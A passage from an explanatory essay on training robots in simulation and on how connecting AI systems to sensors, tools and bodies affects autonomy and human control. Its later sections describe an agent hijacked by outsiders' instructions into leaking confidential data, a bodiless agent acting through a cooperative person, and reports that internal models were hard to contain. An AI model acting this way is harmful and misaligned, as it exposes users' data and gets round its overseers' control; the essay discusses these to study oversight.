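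$$d \le \gamma d + \frac{\gamma\varepsilon R}{2(1-\gamma)} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad d \le \frac{\gamma \varepsilon R}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the highest possible value is 100 and the bound is 49.5. A simulator that misplaces half a percent of the probability at each step could apparently give a score that is off by about half the maximum. Errors in the rewards matter much less. In the version of the lemma in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), rewards that are wrong by up to 0.01 add at most 1 point to the bound.

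The true worst case is milder than 49.5. As Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out, the usual proof lets the simulator misplace another half percent of the whole at every step, even after much of the probability has already gone astray. They keep track of how much is left, and for rewards between 0 and 1 that are the same in both worlds, they get

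$$d \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon/2)}$$

With the same numbers, this bound is about 33.1, and Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches it. In a robot version of their example, a machine earns one point for every step it stays upright. In the simulator it never falls, so its value is 100. In the real world it has a 0.5% chance of falling at each step, and after a fall it can never get up, so its value is 66.9.

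In practice, most robots do better than that because few mistakes are permanent. If the fallen machine has a 10% chance of getting up at each step, its value rises to about 95.7, and the simulator is wrong by only 4.3 points. The lemma covers the worst case, in which the robot never gets up.

It also assumes that the simulator is as wrong everywhere as it is in its worst state, but a simulator can model an upside-down robot very badly without affecting a robot that stays on its feet. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a second version, which uses the model's average error over its training data, plus a penalty for how far the new controller departs from the one that collected the data. Aljalbout and colleagues cite experiments in which a model trained to be accurate where rewards are high gave better control than one trained to be equally accurate everywhere.

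But training can also widen the gap between simulated and real performance, by finding states where the simulator overstates how well the controller will do. Lobel and Parr show that, in the real world, the controller that did best in the simulator can score below the best possible controller by up to twice the bound, or 66.2 points here. The lemma also assumes that the controller has exact information about its state, so a bad camera can cause further losses.

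### What engineers do about the gap

The most direct remedy is to measure the robot. Engineers send it a series of commands, record how it moves, and adjust the simulator's masses, friction and delays until the simulated robot moves the same way.

The trouble is that different settings can produce the same movement. Pushing a block across a table at constant speed takes a force of

$$F = \mu m g$$

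where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, $m$ the mass and $g$ gravity. A 1-kilogram block with a coefficient of 0.4 and a 2-kilogram block with a coefficient of 0.2 both take 3.9 newtons. Speeding up the blocks by a metre per second every second tells them apart, because the light one then takes 4.9 newtons and the heavy one 5.9. Engineers therefore have to choose movements that reveal what they want to know, and repeat the measurements as parts wear.

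Adjusting a simulator's settings won't fix it if it has the wrong kind of physics, such as rigid parts for a soft arm. In that case, engineers can train a neural network on the differences between predicted and recorded movements and use it to correct the simulator. Researchers have done this for a soft pneumatic arm and for the air flow around fast drones. The correction is most reliable for movements like those in the recordings.

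Domain randomization varies the simulator's settings because the engineer doesn't know the right ones. Before each practice run, the program picks the friction, masses, delays, lighting and other settings at random from chosen ranges. The controller is trained to do well on average across these simulated worlds, in the hope that the real one will resemble some of them.

Choosing the ranges is difficult. Suppose a fast walk earns 10 points on a dry floor and none on a wet one, where the robot falls, while a careful walk earns 6 on either. If half of the simulated floors are wet, the careful walk is better on average, with 6 points against 5, and the robot will walk carefully even on dry floors. If only a fifth are wet, the fast walk is better, with 8 points against 6, and the robot will fall on real wet floors. Randomization also can't, except by luck, prepare a robot for something the simulator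 has no setting for.

A robot that could tell the floors apart would earn 10 points on dry ones and 6 on wet ones. A method called rapid motor adaptation tries to give robots this kind of ability. In the simulator, where the friction and load are known, one network compresses them into a short summary, and the controller learns to use it. A second network learns to estimate the summary from the robot's recent movements and sensor readings. On the real robot, where the friction and load aren't given, this estimate keeps changing as the robot moves, so the controller can adjust. But the robot has to move to get this information, so it may not detect a sudden patch of ice until it slips. The quality of the estimate is also limited by the range of conditions in the simulator.

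Engineers can also train on simulated and real data together. Real recordings contain the correct physics and real camera images, and the simulator supplies many more situations than anyone could record. Aljalbout and colleagues describe one method that compares the two and gives less weight to simulated experience where the simulator's physics differs strongly from the real robot's. This only works where real recordings exist for comparison, and those are expensive. The survey does not settle whether the methods needed to keep simulated data realistic will limit how much of it people can produce.

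Engineers can also avoid parts of the gap between simulation and reality. Depth measurements are easier to simulate than colour images, so many controllers trained in simulators use depth. Delays affect a robot less if it moves slowly.

### Cubes, drones and humanoids

In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. An ordinary algorithm decided which faces to turn, and a network trained entirely in simulation controlled the hand. The team's version of domain randomization started with a narrow range of simulated conditions and widened it whenever the network succeeded. The result was remarkable for the time, but the hand wasn't reliable. It solved about 60% of cubes that needed 15 turns, but only about 20% of the hardest scrambles, which needed 26.

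Four years later, a drone controller developed by Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. The controller did most of its practising in a simulator, which the team adjusted to match that particular drone. They flew the real drone, recorded where the simulator's predictions went wrong, and added learned corrections before training the controller further.

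By 2026 humanoid robots could do well on difficult ground without any practice in the real world. *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026) describes a controller for the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, that uses only the robot's onboard depth camera and its joint and motion sensors. In real trials, the robot crossed stepping stones 10 times out of 10, and stairs, gaps and balance beams 9 times out of 10 each. With 37 successes in 40 trials, the true success rate on this course is probably between 80% and 98%. The researchers haven't tested it outdoors or on stones of different heights.

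*Terrain-Indexed Motion Priors and Geometric Support for Extreme Humanoid Parkour* (2026) reports a similar transfer on another humanoid, the Noetix E1. One controller, running on the robot's own computer, handled the obstacles and the transitions between them, and completed four of five mixed courses without a reset. Five trials are too few to estimate the success rate usefully, since the result is compatible with a true rate of 30% or 99%.

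Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) reports that a robot from Skild AI played soccer in the real world after more than 140 years of simulated play against itself. Before playing for goals, it had practised drills based on human movement, so it already had some skills when self-play began.

Picking things up is still harder. Techno-Science's *Este robô aprendeu em 150 000 mundos virtuais* describes FetchMan, a method for training a G1 robot to walk up to an object and grasp it. The robot first learned by imitating computer-generated demonstrations. When adding more demonstrations stopped helping much, the researchers switched to reinforcement learning. Training used over 150,000 simulated scenes in all. With no further training, the real robot succeeded in 73.3% of attempts in scenes it had never encountered. That's impressive for research, but at that success rate, the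 robot would fetch ten objects in a row less than one time in twenty.

The causes of the gap help explain the difference between walking and grasping. A walking robot mostly touches the ground with its feet, and it can often correct a slightly bad step with the next one. A hand touches objects of many shapes and materials, and it can't undo knocking a glass off the table. In the terms of the simulation lemma, walking offers more chances to recover. This only partly supports Brooks's doubts about humanoid dexterity, because he predicted that these robots won't learn it and FetchMan has learned part of it.

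Robots still fail in ways that few simulators include. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58. Hindustan Times' *What the robots are telling us* also describes a robot that lost a leg mid-sprint and another that ran into a wall. A controller trained in a simulator with rigid, unbreakable parts doesn't have to learn to avoid movements that would break off a leg.

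The third premise is therefore too strong. The walking controllers worked on real robots without any further learning, but the phrase "by itself" obscures a lot of work. The general recipe for transfer in Aljalbout and colleagues' paper ends with testing the controller on the real robot, adjusting the simulator to match the results, and training again. Even when a robot has never practised in the real world, its engineers have usually put a good deal of information about that world into the simulator.

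The robot also needs information from the world while it works. The controller learned in advance how to respond to a stone 40 centimetres ahead, but it needs a camera to detect one. For walking, at least, a machine can do nearly all of its learning in a sealed simulation and still be useful once someone connects it to sensors and motors.

### Learned simulators and their scores

Engineers write most simulators by hand from the laws of physics. A newer kind, the learned world model, is a network that predicts what a robot's cameras will show next from what they show now and what the robot does. It is trained on video, often recordings of real robots. With enough footage of folding cloth, it can learn how cloth folds without anyone writing down the rules.

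One popular use of world models is testing robot controllers, which is slow with real robots. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a project that needed 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials. With a world model, the controller receives a starting image and chooses a movement, the model generates the next images, and the controller reacts to those. A person or another AI model then watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

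Researchers most often check whether such scores can be trusted by correlating several controllers' success rates in the world model with their success rates on real robots. A correlation of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line when the two rates are plotted against each other. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports 0.989. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six controllers in 90 sessions each, but its model received each controller's sequence of actions, so the controllers did not have to react to generated images. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.877 for a model trained on a robot's unsupervised play with objects.

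These figures are good, but a high correlation doesn't mean that the predicted success rates are right. If three controllers really succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time and a world model predicts 70%, 80% and 90%, the correlation is a perfect 1. The predictions are good enough to choose the best controller, but they would badly mislead someone deciding whether to let it carry hot soup.

Errors in world models tend to make tasks look easier than they are. Both of the models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) did this, though the comparison is rough because it used only five real runs per task and controller. Some models also show false successes, such as an object in the gripper after a grasp that should have missed.

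Testing robot controllers in a world model can even rank them in the wrong order. World models usually refine each prediction over several rounds, and using fewer rounds makes them faster. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), the controller Octo scored higher than OpenVLA in some models that used only two rounds, although OpenVLA does better on real robots. Other models ranked the two correctly with two rounds.

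Ma and colleagues studied what makes a world model good at this by comparing 324,000 generated clips with real executions. Realistic images mattered less than following the robot's actions faithfully over a long run. A complete run consisted of 20 to 30 clips, each starting where the previous one ended. If each clip had a 98% chance of getting the important events right, a run of 25 clips would get them all right about 60% of the time.

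*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test and got much lower scores. It compared seven world models mainly with conventional simulators, where each run can be repeated under controlled conditions. For each of 20 tasks with two-armed robots, it measured how well the success rates of five controllers in a world model correlated with their success rates in the reference simulator. The best model had an average correlation of 0.597, and two had negative correlations. Two sets of runs in the reference simulator had a correlation of 0.942 with each other, so chance can't explain most of the shortfall.

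They also looked for small changes to a scene that make a controller fail. In one task, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut a controller's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted that turning the bottle would help, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. Over all such comparisons, 95.2% of the models' predictions understated how much the change mattered, so an engineer who relied on them would think the controllers far more robust than they are.

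The high and low correlations are probably both correct, because it is easier to tell good controllers from bad ones over many tasks than to predict how five controllers will do on a single task. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that agreement depends on which controllers one tests. A model that works well with familiar controllers may give wrong results for one that visits new states or exploits the model's flaws. Training a controller inside a world model would tend to produce such a controller.

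A learned world model can contain details of the real world that no engineer would have thought to program. But like any other simulator, it gets no new information from the world while it runs unless someone supplies new observations.

### A fish in a real river

In 2018, Sarma and colleagues proposed taking skills from animals. One of the best examples so far is the simulated zebrafish in *Artificial embodied circuits uncover neural architectures of vertebrate visuomotor behaviors* (Liu, Loring and Zunino, 2025). When a current carries a zebrafish larva along, the riverbed appears to slide past, and the larva swims to cancel the movement. The team built a simulated larva with a neural circuit based on recordings from live fish, then put the same circuit in a robot.

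The simulated larva, simZFish, is 4 millimetres long, with six motors in its tail and a camera on each side of its head. An artificial retina detects motion and sends the signal to a model of the pretectum, a brain region that combines what the two eyes see. Other simulated neurons set how often the fish swims and which way it turns. Like real larvae, it swims in short bursts and glides between them.

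At first the team fed motion signals from each eye's entire view into the circuit, and the reflex failed. Because a fish's eyes are on the sides of its head, a current produces conflicting motion in different parts of the view, and the signals cancelled out. The reflex returned when the team used only the lower rear part of the view. Biologists had already found that this part drives the reflex most strongly in live fish, and the simulation suggests a reason.

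A wrong prediction was even more useful. When the researchers showed the two eyes motion in opposite directions, simZFish turned far more than real fish, which barely turned. According to Robohub's *Simulated zebrafish and a vision-equipped robotic fish* (2026), an account by members of the team, this mismatch led the neuroscientists to return to the microscope and record tens of thousands of neurons. They found that some of the neuron types in the circuit had several subtypes that nobody had noticed. With the subtypes included, the simulation behaved much more like the real fish.

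The updated fish then turned and swam upstream in a simulated river, whichever way it faced at the start. To test the circuit in real water, the team built an 80-centimetre robot called ZBot (Wang-Chen and Ramdya call it ZFish), with two cameras and a small computer running the circuit. They released it in the Chamberonne, a sometimes muddy river near Lausanne.

A drone filmed ZBot from above, and the researchers measured how long it stayed in view. With its motors off, it drifted out of view in 20 seconds. It lasted about 37 seconds when it swam with its "eyes" switched off, and 58 seconds when it swam with vision. So swimming added about 17 seconds, and the visual circuit added another 21. The test with the eyes switched off makes this a good experiment because it separates the effect of vision from the effect of swimming.

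The result is limited evidence about skills. The team discarded about half of the river trials for collisions or lost signals, probably because the circuit has no way of avoiding obstacles. The 58 seconds therefore applies only to trials in which the robot happened not to hit anything. ZBot is also 200 times as long as a larva, and water flows differently around bodies of such different sizes, so the robot tests the circuit's logic but not the larva's swimming. Still, the circuit worked in real light, mud and turbulence, using side cameras that the robot could also use for other things.

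Biologists had long assumed that fish need the lateral line, a row of organs that sense water movement, to hold their position in a current. ZBot holds its position using vision and has no lateral line, so vision can be enough for a robot, and in principle for a fish. This doesn't prove that living fish rely on vision alone. *Swimming with robots* (Ijspeert, Mondada and colleagues, 2026) explains that robots are valuable because they make it easy to test whether one sense is sufficient. Experimenters can show that an animal needs an organ by destroying it, but to show that one sense is sufficient they would have to switch off all the others, which is very difficult in an animal. A robot can be built without them.

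Testing a robot in a real river also avoids having to simulate the water. But the robot has to be waterproof, and motors and batteries are hard to shrink to the size of a larva. The Transmitter's *Neuromechanical models deepen our understanding of animal motor control* recommends building robots, despite the extra work, for other surroundings that are hard to simulate, such as sand, mud and grass. It considers simulations generally faster, cheaper and more accurate for some parts of the body, such as muscles and tendons.

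Experiments like ZBot's are rare. Ijspeert and colleagues found nearly 2,600 papers on designing fish-like robots but only 292 that used a robot to learn about fish. The robot responded to its sensors in only 68 of those, or 23%. In the rest, the robots moved in fixed patterns, so they could be used to study how a tail produces thrust but not to test how a fish uses what it senses.

### A webcam for the fly

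The hobby robot in *Fly Rig Anatomy* has a feedback loop. It runs the male fly connectome with the same simple neurons as Shiu and colleagues' brain model. In each cycle, the program reads the sensors, simulates 20 milliseconds of nervous system activity and sends out commands.

Connecting a webcam to the simulated fly wasn't enough to make it see. In a real fly, the first few stages of vision signal with smoothly varying voltages rather than spikes, which a model made of spiking neurons can't reproduce. When the builder fed the image to the model's light-sensing cells, the signal died out a few stages later, and the neurons that should have carried it onwards fired 0.9 times a second whatever the camera showed.

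The builder replaced those stages with ordinary software, which measures motion in the video and stimulates the fly's motion-detecting neurons directly. Stimulating the neurons that detect approaching objects then made the Giant Fiber, a command neuron that triggers a fly's escape, fire 132 times a second. In the model, visual signals reach this neuron through the fly's own wiring, but only after software has handled the first stages of visual processing.

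The response to ordinary motion is odder. When the neurons that detect front-to-back motion were active in both eyes, the steering neuron DNa02 fired 26 times a second on the left and twice a second on the right. A fly sees front-to-back motion on both sides when it moves straight ahead, so one would expect the two sides to respond about equally. The motion signal reaches DNa02, but the uneven response doesn't look like good steering.

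On the output side, the program reduces the activity of the leg motor neurons to two speeds, one for the robot's left side and one for its right. The robot is a Strandbeest, a machine whose linkages turn a motor's rotation into steps, so the fly's nervous system doesn't have to coordinate any legs. It turns the robot by making one side move faster than the other.

The robot's motion sensors send signals back to its simulated nervous system. Gyroscope readings go to the balance neurons, and the actual speeds of the motors stimulate the neurons that sense leg position. Someone who pushes the robot therefore changes the activity of its nervous system, which nobody can do to Eon's fly from outside the computer.

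But the new information can't improve the model, because nothing in the model learns. Any stimulus above a low threshold also switches on about 410 neurons in the parts of the brain that deal with smell and memory. They then fire about 400 times a second for as long as the robot runs, because the simulated neurons don't tire.

The firing rates show that signals can travel from the software's motion detector to the command neurons, but not whether the sense of balance makes the robot walk any better. ZBot's makers tested whether vision helped their robot by switching off its eyes and timing it again. The rig's builder could run a similar test by tilting the floor and comparing how often the robot ends up against the wall with the gyroscope connected and disconnected.

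## How sensing and acting change autonomy and human control

The webcam-driven fly robot stops its motors after half a second without a command. Eon's fly doesn't need this rule because it can't bump into anything outside the computer. Connecting a system to the world can make it more useful, but then somebody has to decide what it may do without human approval and how to stop it.

### Autonomy, control and controllability

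Autonomy, meaning how much a system does without a person's approval, and human control can both be high or both be low. Eon's fly acts without anyone's approval for as long as the program runs, but its engineers can stop it at any moment and restore everything to how it was, so both are high. Both are low for a lorry whose brakes have failed, because the driver makes every decision but can't stop it.

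*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) also separates autonomy from agency, which it defines as the capacity to act intentionally. An agent with only a calculator can't do much but may run all day unsupervised, while an agent with many tools may have to ask its user before every step.

Control engineers give "controllable" and "observable" technical meanings. A system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time, and observable if its outputs over a period are enough to work out its state. A cart on a straight track, with a motor that can push it both ways, is controllable because the right pushes can bring it to any position at any speed. If its only sensor measures speed, it isn't observable, because a cart that started a metre further along would give the same readings.

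Neither property involves a person. A pencil standing on its point on a moving platform is controllable, and a fast enough machine can keep it upright. But hardly anyone can balance a 15-centimetre pencil on a finger, because once it begins to fall, its tilt grows about sevenfold every 0.2 seconds, which is roughly how long a person takes to react. A 1.5-metre broom is easier because its tilt slightly less than doubles in that time. Adding motors to a machine can leave people with less control, even though it tends to make the machine more controllable in the engineers' sense.

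### How much people let agents do

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the role that remains for the user:

| Level | User's role | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Makes the plans and decisions, and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work, edits the plan and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and can pause the agent, but may be unable to take over |
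| 4 | Approver | Removes obstacles and approves or rejects important actions |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can use an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy regardless of what it is capable of. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) similarly treats capability as one consideration in deciding how much autonomy to allow. Eon's fly is at level 5. Feng and colleagues think the risks of that level may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but that developers may be able to justify it in a simulation or other closed environment.

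The levels describe how much control a design gives users, who may not use it well. An approver who clicks "yes" to everything has no real control. Feng and colleagues raise this problem, and add that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous is about as risky as one that needs none.

More autonomy can give people more control. On the scale in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), an agent at level 3 can decide when to hand control back to a person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places the agents it studied at level 2. They sent emails, ran commands and managed files by themselves, but couldn't reliably recognize when to defer to their owners.

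Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long people let AI agents work on their own. In Claude Code, the company's programming tool, the agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from 25 minutes or less the previous autumn. The increase was smooth across model releases, so growing trust may be part of the explanation.

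New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had stopped approving each step and started watching for problems instead, which works well if they can notice a mistake in time and reverse it.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by its customers' agents. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 actions. If an agent takes 200 actions, each with an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance that at least one of them is irreversible is

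$$1 - 0.992^{200} \approx 80\%$$

Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain jobs. People were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but 67% of those on complex ones, where checking every step takes longer.

Claude itself classified the actions, and Anthropic can't see everything its customers do with the results. The company also sells agents, so its conclusion that models could handle more autonomy than people give them calls for some caution. The figures are from early 2026, and later that year Anthropic's agents spent 11 days on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The longest unsupervised stretches have probably grown since the figures were collected, though people can make many decisions during an 11-day project.

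### What makes a sealed simulation easy to control

Eon's engineers could pause their simulated fly for a month, and it would then continue as if nothing had happened. They can also save its complete state and return to it later. If they start the program from the same state with the same random numbers, the fly does exactly the same thing again.

An engineer can easily predict what a simulated fly will do in the next minute by running a copy. To find out why the fly turned left, the engineer can rerun the last second on a thousand copies, each with a different connection removed. The engineer can also read all 140,000 voltages, though this doesn't guarantee understanding them. If the fly walks into a wall, it damages nothing outside the simulation.

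### What each connection changes

Each connection to the world weakens some of these advantages:

| Connection | What people may be unable to undo | What sets the pace | A typical side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live data | Loss of privacy | Events in the world | Outsiders can influence the system |
| Answers that people read | What readers believe and do | The readers | A forecast changes what it forecasts |
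| Software tools | Sent messages, some payments and deletions | The computer | Harmless steps combine badly |
| A physical body | Injury and breakage | Physics | Damage to whatever is nearby |

If a simulated fly has a webcam but no way to act on the real world, its operators can record the images and replay yesterday's run exactly. They can't find out what the fly will do tomorrow by running a copy today, because they don't have tomorrow's images. A stranger can also change what the fly does by waving a hand in front of the camera. Software agents face a more serious version of this problem. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes "hijacking", in which an outsider's instructions make an agent send out confidential information. This requires both live data, through which the instructions arrive, and a way for the agent to send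 information out.

A system without tools can still affect the world through its answers. Suppose a system forecasts whether a town will run out of rice. If it announces a low risk, people shop normally and the chance of a shortage is 5%. If it announces a high risk, they stock up and the chance is 90%. Both "5%" and "90%" would then be accurate forecasts, and training the system only for accuracy would not favor the harmless one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) discusses self-fulfilling predictions like this. One remedy it proposes is to ask how likely the event would be if someone deleted the answer before anyone read it. In this example, the answer would be 5% if people shop normally when they hear no forecast.

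Readers have time to think before they act, but a system with software tools can act first. If an agent takes 20 actions a second and its user needs ten seconds to notice a problem and stop it, it will take another 200 actions in that time. Developers can make many of these reversible by keeping old versions of files and holding outgoing emails for a few minutes. Side effects are harder to handle because, as Mitchell and colleagues warn, steps that seem safe individually can combine in harmful ways. For example, an agent might delete old backups to free up space and then install an update that damages the current files, and someone approving one step at a time could reasonably agree to both.

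When a machine has a physical body, even stopping it can be dangerous. The fly robot can safely stop its motors because it stands on its legs, but a hovering drone that cut its motors for half a second would fall 1.2 metres. An engineer therefore has to design a safe way to stop, which may mean landing or putting down whatever the robot is carrying.

Still, a system with a body isn't always harder to control than one with software tools. A robot vacuum cleaner can be in only one room at a time, and anyone can pick it up. A program with access to a company's bank account can do more damage in a minute, and thousands of copies of it can run at once.

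### A person as an actuator

Ma and Narayanan's example of a bodiless intelligence, an imaginary language model that must earn a certain amount of money online in a fixed time, is a good test of whether having no actuators makes a system controllable and safe. The model browses the internet, writes its own tools, looks for work it can sell, such as fixing code, and compares which kinds pay best. When a website requires proof that a human is present, or when money has to be transferred, it asks a cooperative person to do it.

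When a person sets the goal but then only follows the agent's instructions, all the ideas have to come from the agent. Ma and Narayanan think that such an agent, at its best, could complete tasks as complex as the person could. If so, taking away the agent's own tools would mostly slow it down, because it could still act through the person by asking them to look up a page or send an email.

A person could refuse an agent's request, but a refusal is only useful if the person understands what the request is for. A request to confirm an account looks much the same whether the agent will use the account to sell code or commit fraud. Bengio and colleagues note that even an AI system confined to an isolated computer can affect the world through the people who operate it. They also note that someone can now run an organization entirely by remote work, so restricting an agent to the internet limits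 it less than it sounds.

Removing actuators still helps people keep control, because the system then has to rely on them to act. A person might carry out 50 requests a day and become suspicious at the tenth, whereas software could finish all 50 in a few seconds. But the system can affect the world unless nobody uses its answers, in which case it is useless as a worker.

AI systems without bodies already worry people who build them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They say that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that the models have been very hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Outsiders can't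 check the test results, and Mills doesn't name the sources.

Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it is also responsible for how it uses models itself. An unreleased model can also have effects outside the company. For example, one helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and other mathematicians can now build on that proof.

### When fewer senses mean less control

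Sensing can also make a system easier to control. Suppose a delivery robot should drive 100 metres in a straight line, but its steering is off by 1°. If it can't sense its position, it ends up

$$100 \times \sin 1^\circ \approx 1.7 \text{ metres}$$

to one side. If it checks its position every 10 metres and aims for the next point on the line, it is only about 0.17 metres off at each check. Over a kilometre, the robot without position sensing would be 17 metres off, while the other would still be within about 0.17.

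The robot that checks its position is also more predictable. Anyone who knows the route can predict roughly where it will be, even without knowing about the faulty steering. To predict where the other robot will end up, they would first have to measure its steering error. Removing a robot's sensors but leaving its motors on can therefore reduce people's control over it.

Feedback only helps if the system responds to it sensibly. Let $e_n$ be the robot's distance from the line, in metres, at check $n$, and let $k$ be the fraction of that distance that it tries to correct before the next check. Then, roughly,

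$$e_{n+1} = (1-k)\,e_n + 0.17$$

The robot stays 0.17 metres off with $k = 1$ and settles at about 0.35 metres off with $k = 0.5$. With $k = 2.5$ it overshoots further with each correction, and after 100 metres it is about 4 metres off, which is worse than having no position sensor. The sensor must also be accurate, because if its readings are off by 5 metres, the robot will follow a line 5 metres from the correct one.

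People can provide feedback too. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic can't tell whether Claude Code stopped at the right moments. But an agent that can't ask has to guess what its user meant, and a wrong guess early in a long task affects everything that follows, like the steering error.

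### Intelligence without goals

Bengio and colleagues propose keeping control of a powerful system by building it without goals. They think an AI system needs three things to be dangerous in the way they fear: intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). Their "Scientist AI" would be highly intelligent but have very little ability to act and no goals. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The system would start afresh with every question, so it couldn't carry a plan from one to the next.

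Silver and Sutton want to reward agents for the real consequences of their actions. Bengio and colleagues propose almost the opposite for their Scientist AI. Its training would ignore the consequences of its answers, because a system rewarded for consequences learns to bring them about. But it then couldn't learn from how its answers turned out, so people would have to run experiments and add the results to its data.

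Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the idea further. During training, their Predictor treats most text as evidence that someone made a claim, not as evidence that the claim is true. It can then explain why people write what they do without adopting their goals. Ordinary code around the Predictor handles any searching or use of tools, and a guardrail checks answers before releasing them. If $p$ is the predicted chance of harm when the system gives an answer, and $p_0$ the chance when it stays silent, the guardrail withholds the answer when

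$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is a threshold that people choose. With $\alpha = \log 2$, for example, the guardrail blocks any answer that more than doubles the odds of harm. It would block an increase from one in a million to three in a million but allow one from 50% to 60%, which only raises the odds from 1 to 1.5. Whoever sets the threshold would have to think about cases like these.

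The paper's main theorem is that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a Predictor that causes serious harm despite the guardrail. Such a Predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training rewards that pattern. Suppose a disaster could happen only if the Predictor missed 20 separate warnings, and it had a 10% chance of accidentally missing each one. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of missing all 20 would be $10^{-20}$. But the mistakes might not be independent, since a Predictor that had no data on a certain poison might miss every warning about it.

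The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes of that kind, or deliberate misuse. The paper also lists requirements for the step that separates claims from facts but doesn't give a finished method for it. The training rules forbid developers from choosing new versions based on the effects of earlier ones. A company that kept whichever version its customers liked best would break that rule, even if it didn't change the training program.

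Any larger system with tools would need its own safety argument. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which such a system proposes to install a software patch, and combines the Predictor with independent checks and operational controls. LawZero, the nonprofit behind the research, says in its announcement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that it is now working on agentic extensions.

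### Why tools tend to become agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that act will tend to outcompete systems that only give advice. One reason is speed, since a person who takes 30 seconds to approve each recommendation needs more than eight hours to approve a thousand, while a program that carries out its own recommendations might finish in minutes. Another is that an agent can learn more efficiently, because it can choose what data to collect and what experiments to run.

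The last few years have mostly gone as Branwen expected. Developers turned language models, originally text predictors, into agents that browse and write software, and users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could also turn a Scientist AI into an agent. A short program could ask it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answer, feed back the result and ask again. The whole system would then behave like an agent, even though the Predictor would still have no goals.

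This argument is about incentives, so laws or liability for damage could change the outcome. More autonomy also isn't always more useful. In Feng and colleagues' example, someone practising a language gains little from an agent that does all the translating. And a Scientist AI doesn't have to compete with agents if developers use it to check the agents' actions. Checking would slow the agents down, though probably much less than waiting for a person. But Bengio and colleagues say the checker must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so developers would have to keep improving it as agents improved.

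### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. They compared the benefits and risks described in research, surveys, news articles and product marketing, and concluded that the risk to people rises as they hand over more control. They rank autonomy by how much the model's output controls a program. At the lowest level, the output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, it determines which functions run and when the program stops. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code.

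Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy differently from Feng and colleagues. An agent that writes its own code but asks permission before running it is at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale but only at level 4 of Feng and colleagues'. The difference affects what a ban on full autonomy would cover. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but many programming agents already write and run code. Mitchell and colleagues' written definition is narrower than their scale because it requires the agent to go beyond predefined constraints, so they might accept a programming agent confined to an isolated computer.

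Their best example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on the way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning systems and found the error. This is a good argument for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons. It is also an argument for independent sensors, because without a second warning system people would have had nothing to check the alarm against.

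According to Mitchell and colleagues, supporters of full autonomy hope it will help us understand human intelligence, make up for human error or solve problems such as climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that even a system as generally capable as a person should leave people some control. They find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, though they also say that agents become more helpful as their autonomy grows. Feng and colleagues suggest that full autonomy could help when information is too complex for the user to understand, because the user's involvement may introduce errors. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) takes the more moderate position that deploying fully autonomous agents in complex real situations may be premature.

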